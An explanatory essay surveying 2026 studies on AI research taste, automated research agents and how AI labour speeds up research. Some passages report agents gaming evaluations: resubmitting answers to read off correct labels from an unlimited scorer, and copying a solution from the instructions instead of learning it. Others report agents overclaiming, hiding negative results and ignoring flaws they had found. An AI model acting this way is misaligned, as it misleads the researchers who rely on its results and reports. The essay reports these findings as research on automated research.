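*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model can predict which of two research ideas does better in experiments. Each pair came from a published paper that had compared the two methods, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards. Given the methods without the results, the model had to pick the one that had won on more benchmarks. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended. GPT-4.1 got about 52% right.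 After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, and with a program that searched older papers for evidence, it got 77%.

Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing, which is hard to tell from their scoring. They asked about each pair of ideas twice, reversing the order the second time, and gave credit only if both answers were right. A model that guessed afresh each time would score 25%, while one that guessed once and picked the same idea again would score 50%. So GPT-4.1 may have had some ability before training that the scoring missed because its answers were inconsistent.

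For the comparison with people, 25 experts in language processing judged 45 of the pairs, and five experts judged each pair. They spent about nine minutes on each answer.

| Who made the prediction | Correct out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 (49%) |
| Best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | 27 (60%) |
| Trained system | 29 (64%) |

The system got seven more pairs right than the experts' majority vote, a lead of about one and a half standard errors, so the evidence that it beats experts is only suggestive. Each expert's answer matched the majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if all five had tossed coins. With only a summary and nine minutes, experienced researchers showed almost no ability to predict which idea would work. They might do better with a day to run a small pilot.

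Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) got a similar improvement from a much smaller model in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They trained it on results from public leaderboards in language processing, and it predicted the winner in 77% of new pairs, compared with 61% for GPT-5. On pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and the properties of molecules, both models scored 46%. Those pairs were harder because they included closer contests, but the trained model's accuracy fell by 31 percentage points and GPT-5's by only 15.

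So most of the small model's advantage was confined to the field it had trained on, as one would expect if taste consists of rules of thumb for a particular domain. But some of the learning carried over. Another version, which Mule and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, scored 49% in the other fields and 67% on Wen and colleagues' test pairs, without training on that dataset.

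These findings also suggest that a model can learn tacit knowledge, or judgement it can't explain, if there are enough known results to learn from. Training GPT-4.1 on the results alone worked, but when Wen and colleagues trained it on its own written reasoning, its accuracy was only 48%. The model learned to predict which method will win on a given benchmark, which is a separate question from whether the benchmark is worth improving on.

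### Ideas before and after the work

Experts usually have to judge an idea before anyone has tried it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well such judgements hold up once the work is done. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one idea to carry out. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. The researchers each spent about 100 hours on their idea and wrote a short paper. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from then scored the projects out of 10.

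| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

On every measure, the AI ideas started with higher scores than the human ideas, but their scores fell significantly more after the projects were carried out. They finished behind, but with only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance. The study is therefore stronger evidence that experts overrated the AI ideas than that the human ideas were better. Poor execution is unlikely to explain the larger drop, because reviewers gave the two groups almost identical scores for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model, and scores for newer models'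 ideas may fall less.

Si and colleagues found that, in most cases, an idea's scores before the work correlated only weakly with its scores afterwards. This is a problem for any measure based on experts' preferences. The *TASTE* preferences also came from researchers judging AI-written proposals that nobody had carried out. A model that predicted experts' preferences perfectly could therefore still be poor at choosing projects that succeed.

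### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested smaller decisions, which come up many times in a project. It used sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and found 129 moments where the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Several Claude models read the session up to each of these moments and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's idea was better. It preferred the proposal of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, 51% of the time, and that of Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, 64% of the time.

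Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, a score above 50% doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than the researcher. Anthropic also tried 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and there the models' proposals won only about 20% of the time. Suppose every decision in a session is one of these two kinds, and Mythos Preview wins 64% of the first and 20% of the second. It would then win more than half the time only if the researcher had gone wrong in more than 68% of the decisions.

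The rise from 51% to 64% is about twice its standard error, and it is more informative than either figure alone because both models faced the same moments. But the judge is a weak point. A Claude model may be biased toward the way newer Claude models reason, and judging with the outcome known can reward lucky suggestions and penalize sensible checks that happened to find nothing. The 20% result shows that the judge doesn't always favor the AI, though it could still have a smaller bias. Having people judge a sample of the proposals, without knowing who made them, would help to settle this.

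*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoids the need for such a judge by using problems on which every attempt gets a score. The model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, but the same coding agent always runs the experiments, so the model's own coding skill matters less. A model that reaches an expert's score with half as much computation counts as having twice the expert's taste. Like the AI Futures Model, *TasteVal* treats taste as a multiplier, but it leaves out the choice of problem. Jaffe and Sherburn work at P-Zero Research, whose preliminary results the AI Futures forecasters used.

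Jaffe and Sherburn compared 20 models with the best of at least two experts on each task. Between 2023 and December 2025, the best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months. Since then, it has doubled about every three months, which would be a sixteenfold increase in a year. But the confidence interval for the doubling time is 1.7 to 5 months, so the yearly increase could be from about fivefold to 130-fold.

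An experiment is also not worth running if everyone can guess the result. In *rTaste* (2026), agents propose five inexpensive experiments and forecast the results before running them. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed most of the experiments that were non-obvious and also went beyond the paper they started from. On average, a team of agents running on one model did not propose measurably better experiments than a single agent. That supports Barak's reply to the reader who expected diverse teams of AI researchers, since copies of one model seem to add little.

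### One taste or several

The project on reversed digits could do well on one of these measures and badly on another. An experienced researcher might find the idea stale, but the paper might still collect citations because its code is easy to reuse. Reversed digits might beat normal ones on every benchmark, and an agent might need very few experiments to find that out.

| What counts as right | People | AI |
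|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers' preferences (Baig and colleagues) | 77% | 60% (best model) |
| Ideas in 2026 papers (*IdeaTaste*) | 100%, by definition | 18% (average) |
| Which method wins on benchmarks (Wen and colleagues, 45 pairs) | 49% | 64% (trained system) |

People lead in the first two rows and AI leads in the third. Human choices define the right answer in the first two rows, which gives people a built-in advantage there, so this reversal is only limited evidence against a single scale. Comparing the same model on different tests is fairer. Claude Opus 5 matched experts in P-Zero's preliminary results but scored 51% on *TASTE*, which is about chance. A model can apparently be good at finding out what works without being good at predicting what safety researchers will value.

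Predicting what others value may not be an ability. A model that shares one researcher's liking for novelty isn't more skilled than a model that shares another's preference for tractable projects. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) therefore treats a model's choices as a description of its taste. Models choose between the next step that a paper's authors recommended and a plausible alternative from a related paper. To find out how many parts taste has, someone would need to give the same people and models all of these tests and see which scores rise and fall together.

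### Whether training can supply taste

Anthropic suggests that research taste may be another ability that AI lacks at first and later acquires, as it did the ability to explain jokes. Several results fit this view. Claude's proposals for the next step improved within months, the multiplier in *TasteVal* is growing quickly, and training raised GPT-4.1's accuracy at predicting results from about 52% to 77%.

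The opposing view is that taste depends on signals that training can't supply. Anthropic concedes that more data and computing power might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. In each of the improvements above, a result was available soon after the decision, or a published paper had already recorded it. Choosing a question gives no such feedback, because the question's value may take decades to appear, as it did with Hardy's number theory, and nobody finds out where the fifty questions that the researcher rejected would have led.

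Developers could use experts' preferences as a substitute, but the experts agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussion, and Si and colleagues found that experts overrated AI ideas. Scores on *TASTE* have not clearly improved over time. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, scored 56%, five points more than Opus 5, which came out nine months later. But the benchmark has only 92 pairs, so a modest improvement could easily go undetected.

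The evidence favours the view that taste is a learnable skill when it comes to choosing experiments on a problem someone else has set, but doesn't yet favour either view when it comes to choosing the problem. The answer depends largely on whether practice at decisions with quick results also improves decisions without them. Mule and colleagues found only a little transfer between fields, but they trained a small model on about 10,000 pairs from one field, and a leading laboratory could train a far stronger model on many fields.

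Missing feedback is not a decisive objection either, because human researchers also never learn what their rejected questions would have produced. Many people still believe that some researchers choose questions much better than others. If that belief is right, it must be possible to learn taste from partial feedback. But the belief rests mostly on reputation, and the experts who tried to predict which of two ideas would work did no better than chance.

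## Whole research projects done by AI agents

An agent that does well on single decisions may still fail at a whole project, because each choice affects what follows. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests whole projects with "shadow evaluations". An agent takes on the research question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. Because the paper is unpublished, the agent can't look up the findings or remember them from training.

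The two research questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to warn users of AI models for tabular data when new data differ too much from the old. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for model calls, additional credit for computing, and access to the web. It could start copies of itself as assistants and send drafts to AI reviewers.

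The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, wrote complete papers and fixed nearly every technical fault they met. In one case, four rented machines kept crashing until the agent found that a system directory was missing. The agents' success at fixing faults surprised the team's collaborators. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about this before the runs had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

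But the authors rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. The team had already helped the agents by patching a bug in the harness, asking for clearer prose, and adding the sixth day because the agents' own reviewer was still rejecting their drafts.

### Where the two projects went wrong

Both graders found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to what the graders had first tried themselves. But the agents responded poorly to disappointing experiments. They tested ideas on small datasets that they had invented or picked by hand, and dropped an idea after one weak result. Since they started with their most ambitious ideas, each rejection left them with something less interesting.

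In the project on tables, the agent dropped six approaches in the first 14 hours and tried no new ones in the remaining days. It concluded that the model's internal workings held no usable warning signal. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called that "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. Kirgis and colleagues describe this as a failure to backtrack. The two agents reran experiments and added checks, but neither started again when its whole approach had failed.

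The agents were also poor judges of what a good conference paper needs. The AI reviewer in their own setup rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds and found many of the faults human graders later found, such as hand-picked examples. But it listed serious faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. They also trusted the most lenient outside reviewing tool too much, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

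Even when the agents accepted a serious criticism, they responded without much creativity. If a reviewer objected to an experiment's design, the agents narrowed the claim or added a caveat, where a good researcher might have designed a stronger test of the same idea. David Africa, who graded the paper on personas, wrote that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

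The agents also managed their time and money badly. The agent working on personas planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five, and both agents left more than half their credit for model calls unspent. Finally, they lost track of instructions as the days passed. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

To check whether the harness had caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues gave the question about tables to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent found and used a real dataset in which the data had changed, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied mostly on artificial changes. Otherwise it failed in much the same ways. Its experiments were too small to settle anything, and it made no new contribution. It made the opposite mistake with money, spending its $3,000 in just over two days and leaving only a few hundred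 dollars for writing the paper.

### Two cases and two interested graders

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders were not neutral. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and after months on the same questions they may have preferred their own approaches. Both graders also co-authored the evaluation. The core team has publicly argued that runaway self-improvement by AI is unlikely soon, and it acknowledges that this could have influenced the study. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* says the team would like people who disagree with it to help run future studies.

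A bigger problem is that nobody gave a human researcher the same question and the same six-day deadline. The original papers took far longer. A capable graduate student might also have written something that deserved rejection in six days, and NeurIPS rejects most submissions. The agents also had to produce a paper, so they could not report that the work had led nowhere.

A reader of the essay objected that budgeting time, keeping to a goal and deciding when to call in a reviewer may depend on the harness as much as on the model, so better software might fix some of the failures. The Codex run is only weak evidence against this, because the team had spent less time adapting that setup.

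The engineering result is more reliable than the rejections because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the papers. The rejections show that two leading models could not turn reasonable first ideas into a convincing answer to these questions, but not how much better a person would have done in six days.

### Projects with a score to improve

Agents have done much better on projects that come with a number to improve, as the verifier's rule would predict. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe a project that Anthropic published in April 2026. It asked how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the experiments, a small model labels examples and a larger one learns from the labels. The measure of success is

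performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where the ceiling is the score the student would reach if it trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. The comparison favors the agents, which worked 800 hours in total, while two people working eight hours a day for a week would work 112. The agents also started from the researchers' results, according to Anthropic, and they could invent methods and submit an unlimited number of answers for scoring.

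Some of the gain disappeared in new settings. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but a second method worked only on mathematics. When the team tried another of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, which could be noise. The team suspects it set up this test poorly, since it tried only one simple way of getting the model's preferences.

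Anthropic points out that people chose the problem and the scoring. People also influenced the search. Agents that were each assigned a different starting direction made faster progress and finished with a higher score than agents that chose their own, which soon converged on a few familiar approaches. But a fixed workflow made the agents worse, because it pushed them into full experiments before they had run a quick, small test of an idea.

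The unlimited scoring also gave the agents a way to cheat that none of the researchers had foreseen. If a question has two possible answers, an agent can change one prediction, resubmit and see from the score which answer is right. Some agents did this for the five predictions they were least sure of.

### What 28 researchers' ideas can be compared with

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and used the scores to improve them.

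Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks, and the score was the geometric mean of the improvements, so a method that helped on all but one benchmark scored zero. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten behaviours, the agents' top method improved results on a benchmark they had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

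For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the behaviours, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers could not see a score and revise their ideas. This matters a great deal because one weak benchmark reduces the score to zero. For three of the seven behaviours, no human idea that passed the check on general abilities scored above zero.

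Chen and colleagues decline to call this a direct comparison, partly because the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts. There were only about four human ideas for each behaviour. If the agents' methods and the human ideas were all independent draws from the same distribution, the best one for a given behaviour would be an agent's 97% of the time, and the agents would win on all seven behaviours about 82% of the time. So the result is good evidence that cheap, repeated trials beat a few untested ideas, but almost no evidence about whose individual ideas are better. The cheap trials may matter more to a company that wants a working method, since an agent cost about $4 an hour in model calls, compared with $150 for a researcher.

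In a better test of human guidance, Chen and colleagues compared 30 new runs that each started from one human idea with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, although assigning different directions had helped in the April project. The newer model may need less guidance, or the ten behaviours may be easier because researchers have already published many ways of treating them. Every run began with a survey of that literature, so even the unguided agents drew on human ideas.

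In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After about 60 hours, it had raised that version's score on an automated audit to 65%, close to the released model's 72%, using only about 2,400 training examples. The agent had used the same audit as its target, so the score probably overstates how well its method works. The audit also covered only the ten behaviours, while Anthropic's own training has to address many others.

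### Eight hundred projects, stage by stage

Measuring how often each kind of failure occurs requires many more projects. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AutoResearchEval, a set of 100 tasks in seven scientific fields. In each task, an agent learns what was known before a paper and what puzzle remained, but not the paper's solution. Thirty of the tasks have a target to beat, while in the other 70 the agent gets no indication of whether it is making progress. Eight combinations of a model and a harness each attempted every task, for a total of 800 runs.

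An AI judge then searched each run's code, data and report for 45 kinds of failure and found about 16 per run. The table gives one common failure from each stage.

| Stage | Common failure | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Choosing a measure that doesn't fit the task | 68.1% |
| Reading | Searching too little of the literature | 54.9% |
| Execution | Writing code that doesn't match the reported method | 72.1% |
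| Analysis | Drawing a conclusion that the method doesn't support | 77.5% |
| Writing | Claiming too much and hiding negative results | 78.1% |
| Self-review | Finding a serious flaw but leaving the conclusion unchanged | 82.5% |

Most of the code ran, but it often did something other than what the report described, and the execution row mainly reflects these mismatches. Crashes, numerical errors and similar engineering faults made up only 7.9% of everything the judge found.

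The most frequent failure matches what Kirgis and colleagues saw, though the two groups worked separately and used different methods. In both studies, the agents often knew what was wrong with their work and reported the work anyway. One agent in AutoResearchEval had to solve six related problems and was scored on the average. It scored −12.1 on one problem and noted that this result dominated the average. After one more failed attempt, it spent its remaining effort on a problem where it was already ahead, raising that score from 0.38 to 0.79. Reducing the −12.1 loss by a tenth would have raised the average about three times as much.

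Giving agents a target caused other problems. In one task, an agent was supposed to learn to solve equations from examples. The instructions included the exact solution to one equation, so the agent submitted that formula without ever opening the training data.

These rates need some caution because one failure can cause others. An agent that plans a bad experiment may also be marked down for its analysis and conclusions, so the stage with the highest rate is not necessarily where projects first go wrong. The judge also makes mistakes. On 50 runs that people had labelled, about 85% of the failures it reported were also marked by people, and it found about 81% of the failures people had marked. Fei and colleagues have less confidence in the categories that require judgement, including the one at the top of the list. No one applied the same checklist to human work for comparison, and many published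 papers also claim too much.

Fei and colleagues conclude that agents lack a "metacognitive loop", meaning the habit of checking their own work and acting on what they find, and that the fault lies in the models. The evidence for blaming the models is weak. Each model ran in only one harness, and six of the eight ran in Claude Code, so the study can't separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. Fei and colleagues themselves suggest that software could refuse to accept a report until the agent has dealt with the flaws it listed. That wouldn't help an agent that never thought of a second hypothesis, because it wouldn't list the omission as a flaw.

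### Familiar methods and few new ones

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, gave seven models 36 automatically scored tasks. In each task, an agent starts with a working solution that could be much better, such as a slow program, and has two to 12 hours to improve it. Li and colleagues measured three parts of the process separately. Solution framing measures how high the agent's best score climbs and how soon. Execution measures how reliably its changes produce working results. Feedback control measures whether it keeps its best result and recovers from setbacks.

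| Model | Final score | Solution framing | Execution | Feedback control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.739 | 0.612 | 0.967 | 0.920 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 0.555 | 0.958 | 0.858 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.652 | 0.555 | 0.889 | 0.920 |

The stages are scored differently, so the low framing scores don't prove that framing is the weakest stage. An agent loses marks for framing whenever it takes time to reach a high score, while for execution its changes only have to work. Comparing models on the same measure is safer. GPT-5.5 was better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at execution and worse at feedback control, although their final scores were almost the same. Opus 4.7 was first on framing and execution but third on feedback control, so there seem to be both a general factor and separate strengths.

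The agents' weakest area also depended on the task. When they developed models, they were best at execution and worst at feedback control. When they wrote low-level code for graphics chips, they were good at keeping improvements but had trouble finding them.

For each model and task, Li and colleagues took the best solution from three runs and asked AI judges whether its method was new. The judges found a new method in only three of the 252 solutions. The rest mainly adapted or combined known techniques. Jaffe and Sherburn also found little novelty when they sorted the experiments that models had proposed in *TasteVal*. None of the about 1,600 experiments from the most successful tenth of runs counted as "invented". Before GPT-5.6 Sol, at most one in 30 of each model's experiments counted as "modified", which is a less demanding class.

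People wouldn't necessarily have been more original. Most human research also adapts known methods, and many of these tasks may not need anything else. Chen and colleagues had an AI judge score the novelty of methods out of 100 for two of their ten behaviours. The agents' winning methods scored 39 and 42, and the human ideas scored 36 and 41. When they made agents discard any method the judge rated too familiar, the winning methods scored 64 and 66 and did at least as well on the benchmarks. In a separate audit, one of these methods did much better than the ordinary method and the other did worse. So agents can depart from familiar methods when required to, but this doesn't reliably improve the results.

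AI agents also have trouble carrying out work, especially long tasks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) contains 77 long tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 15 models, completed 37 of them, and the models together passed only 17% of their runs. These tasks are not research projects, but a project that required several tasks like them would often fail before anyone judged its ideas.

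### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own metrics, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's definition as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction". The definition includes work that would take a skilled researcher several days, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

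Under the definition, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes it, researchers choose the work and hand limited parts of it to several agents at once. A task that people direct in this way is at most AL4 on Epoch AI's scale.

OpenAI also reported 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. eWeek explains that this figure measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

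The claim is compatible with the two rejected papers. Someone who gives an intern a well-defined task has already chosen the question and decided what counts as an answer, and can stop the work if it isn't making progress. In the shadow evaluations, people supplied only the question. OpenAI's next target, for March 2028, is an "automated AI researcher", which Fortune describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. Such a system would also have to recognise when a question or method is no longer worth pursuing, which neither Opus 4.8 nor GPT-5.6 Sol did well.

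## How automated tasks add up to faster research

An AI system that does excellent engineering but can't tell when to give up on an idea could be very useful to a laboratory or of little use, depending on how the abilities that a project needs combine. Suppose a project needs four abilities. A human researcher has a level of 5 in each, and an AI system has 10 in three of them and 0.5 in the fourth. In the last column of the table, the two work as a team, and whoever is better at each task does it.

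| Rule | Human (5, 5, 5, 5) | AI (10, 10, 10, 0.5) | Team (10, 10, 10, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Sum | 20 | 30.5 | 35 |
| Product | 625 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Minimum | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |

The AI leads by maximum and by sum, and the human leads by product and by minimum.

The maximum fits work where one great strength is enough, which Wei believes is true of AI research. The sum fits a list of unrelated jobs, such as fixing one program and reproducing another group's results, where failing at one doesn't affect the others. The product fits a project that has to clear Shockley's hurdles one after another. The minimum fits a long proof, which is only as sound as its weakest step.

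Three of the rules also depend on the units. If someone measured the fourth ability in units a twentieth of the size, the human would have (5, 5, 5, 100) and the AI (10, 10, 10, 10). The human would then have the higher maximum and sum, and the AI the higher minimum. Only the product would give the same comparison as before, with the human 25% ahead. The other three rules make sense only if all four abilities share a unit, such as tasks per day.

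### What a mixed team gains

The team in the table does eight times as well as the human alone by the product rule, but no better by the minimum rule. Most real teams are somewhere in between, because their members' time is limited. Suppose each level is the number of tasks completed per day, and a project consists of one task of each kind. The human completes 1.25 projects a day. The AI completes only 0.43, because it spends two days on each task of the fourth kind. Working separately, they complete about 1.7 projects a day together. If the human does all the tasks of the fourth kind and uses any spare time to help with the others, they complete 3.75.

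Suppose the AI improves to 6 at the fourth task, so that it is better than the human at everything. Working separately, they complete about 3.4 projects a day. With the best division of labour, they still complete 3.75, with the human on the fourth task. The human has what economists call a comparative advantage in that task. The human is worse than the AI at all four tasks, but by the least in the fourth, so the AI's time is more valuable on the other tasks.

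Comparative advantage ensures that human researchers have something useful to do, but it doesn't ensure that their work makes much difference. If the company can afford 100 copies of the improved AI, those copies complete 214 projects a day without any help, and the human adds fewer than two.

### Amdahl's law

AI seldom speeds up every part of a project by the same factor. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the overall effect:

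speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the accelerated work, and s is how many times faster that work becomes. If 90% of a 100-hour project goes ten times faster, that part takes nine hours instead of 90. The remaining ten hours don't change, so the project takes 19 hours, an overall speed-up of about 5.3. Even if AI did the 90% instantly, the project would still take ten hours, so the speed-up can't exceed 10.

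AI as Normal Technology uses this law to argue that if many bottlenecks remain, a hundredfold speed-up in the parts that suit AI would speed up the whole only slightly. The overall speed-up depends on p. Research goes about twice as fast if half the work is sped up a hundredfold, and about nine times as fast if 90% of it is.

The law describes a single project in which the researcher waits while the agents work. A researcher who starts another project in the meantime spends only ten hours on each, and so completes ten times as many, even though the agents are not instantaneous. Anthropic describes this kind of gain when it argues that people can steer far more work if setting the direction is only a single-digit percentage of it. At 5%, a researcher could direct 20 times as many projects. These figures leave out the time it takes to check the agents' work. If checking adds ten hours to each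 project, the researcher in the first example completes five times as many projects instead of ten.

### Labour and compute

Even with unlimited labour, a laboratory still needs computing power for its experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily one input can replace another. If σ is high, researchers can make up for scarce chips by thinking harder about which experiments to run. If it is close to zero, each experiment needs a fixed amount of both, and extra researchers have nothing to do. A standard formula for research output is

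R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

where L is labour, E is computing power for experiments, and both start at 1. The table shows what happens to R if AI multiplies labour while computing power stays the same.

| σ | Ten times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 |

(At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of L × E. At σ = 0.5 it gives the same results as Amdahl's law with p at 50%.)

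Nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence and reports that Whitfill and Wu's attempt to estimate it from changes in relative prices was inconclusive.

People who expect compute to be a bottleneck can point to how companies use it. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI spent 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. They also cite Gundlach and others, who found that algorithmic progress in pre-training was about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If many improvements help only in very large models, researchers can't find or confirm them with small experiments, however many agents they have.

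However, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that compute grows about 3.3-fold a year. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic this autumn and reported no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* As thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A bottleneck could also arise after the period METR studied.

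AI labour runs on chips that could otherwise run experiments, which complicates the comparison. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest settling the matter with an experiment in which a company gives its teams random amounts of labour and compute. That would be expensive, and a cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both.

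### More code, and who reads it

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. In March, it asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

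The wording of that question matters because it excludes work that people used to neglect and AI now does. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save the company four years of work, because no one would have spent that long on them.

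Anthropic also found that human review of code had become a bottleneck. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem in detail at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it is merged.

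The company gave its developers AI coding tools without spending limits. By April 2026, they were making 44 pull requests a month each, up from 21 in early 2025. Some of that rise may have had other causes, because the company did not assign the tools at random. He and colleagues estimated a 1.46-fold gain by comparing each developer with their own earlier record and allowing for company-wide changes. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. However, He and colleagues believe these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

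The number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them rose only by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company coped mainly by relying less on people.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a human-written review comment | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Amdahl's law, read strictly, implies that output could rise no faster than reviewing did. The company got past this limit by having people do less of the reviewing. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is some evidence that quality held up. But that measure can miss code that works now but will be hard to maintain, and a company that reviews less may notice fewer faults.

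Reviewing with AI doesn't necessarily make things easier for the people who remain responsible. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found that those who had adopted AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI and found that pull requests with traces of AI were less likely to get a human review, by a median of eight percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI most rather than how reviewers treat AI-written code.

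### From writing code to shipping it

Merged code is only a step towards finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, to measure how much of the gain reached finished software. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

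| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The drop from 17.3 to 2.8 may mean little, because AI can write long programs where a person would write short ones. The drop from 2.8 to 1.3 is more informative. Demirer and colleagues explain it with the economic idea of weak links, in which the stages that people still do limit the gains from the stages that AI has sped up. The pattern fits an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next. At that value, even unlimited code would increase releases only modestly.

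On four app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps were poor or people had trouble finding them.

These developers were not AI researchers, and they were producing releases rather than discoveries. The nearest equivalent of a release in research would be a better model or a result that other researchers build on. If the pattern carries over, a laboratory whose researchers run nearly three times as many experiments probably would not produce three times as many such models or results.

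### How much faster models improve

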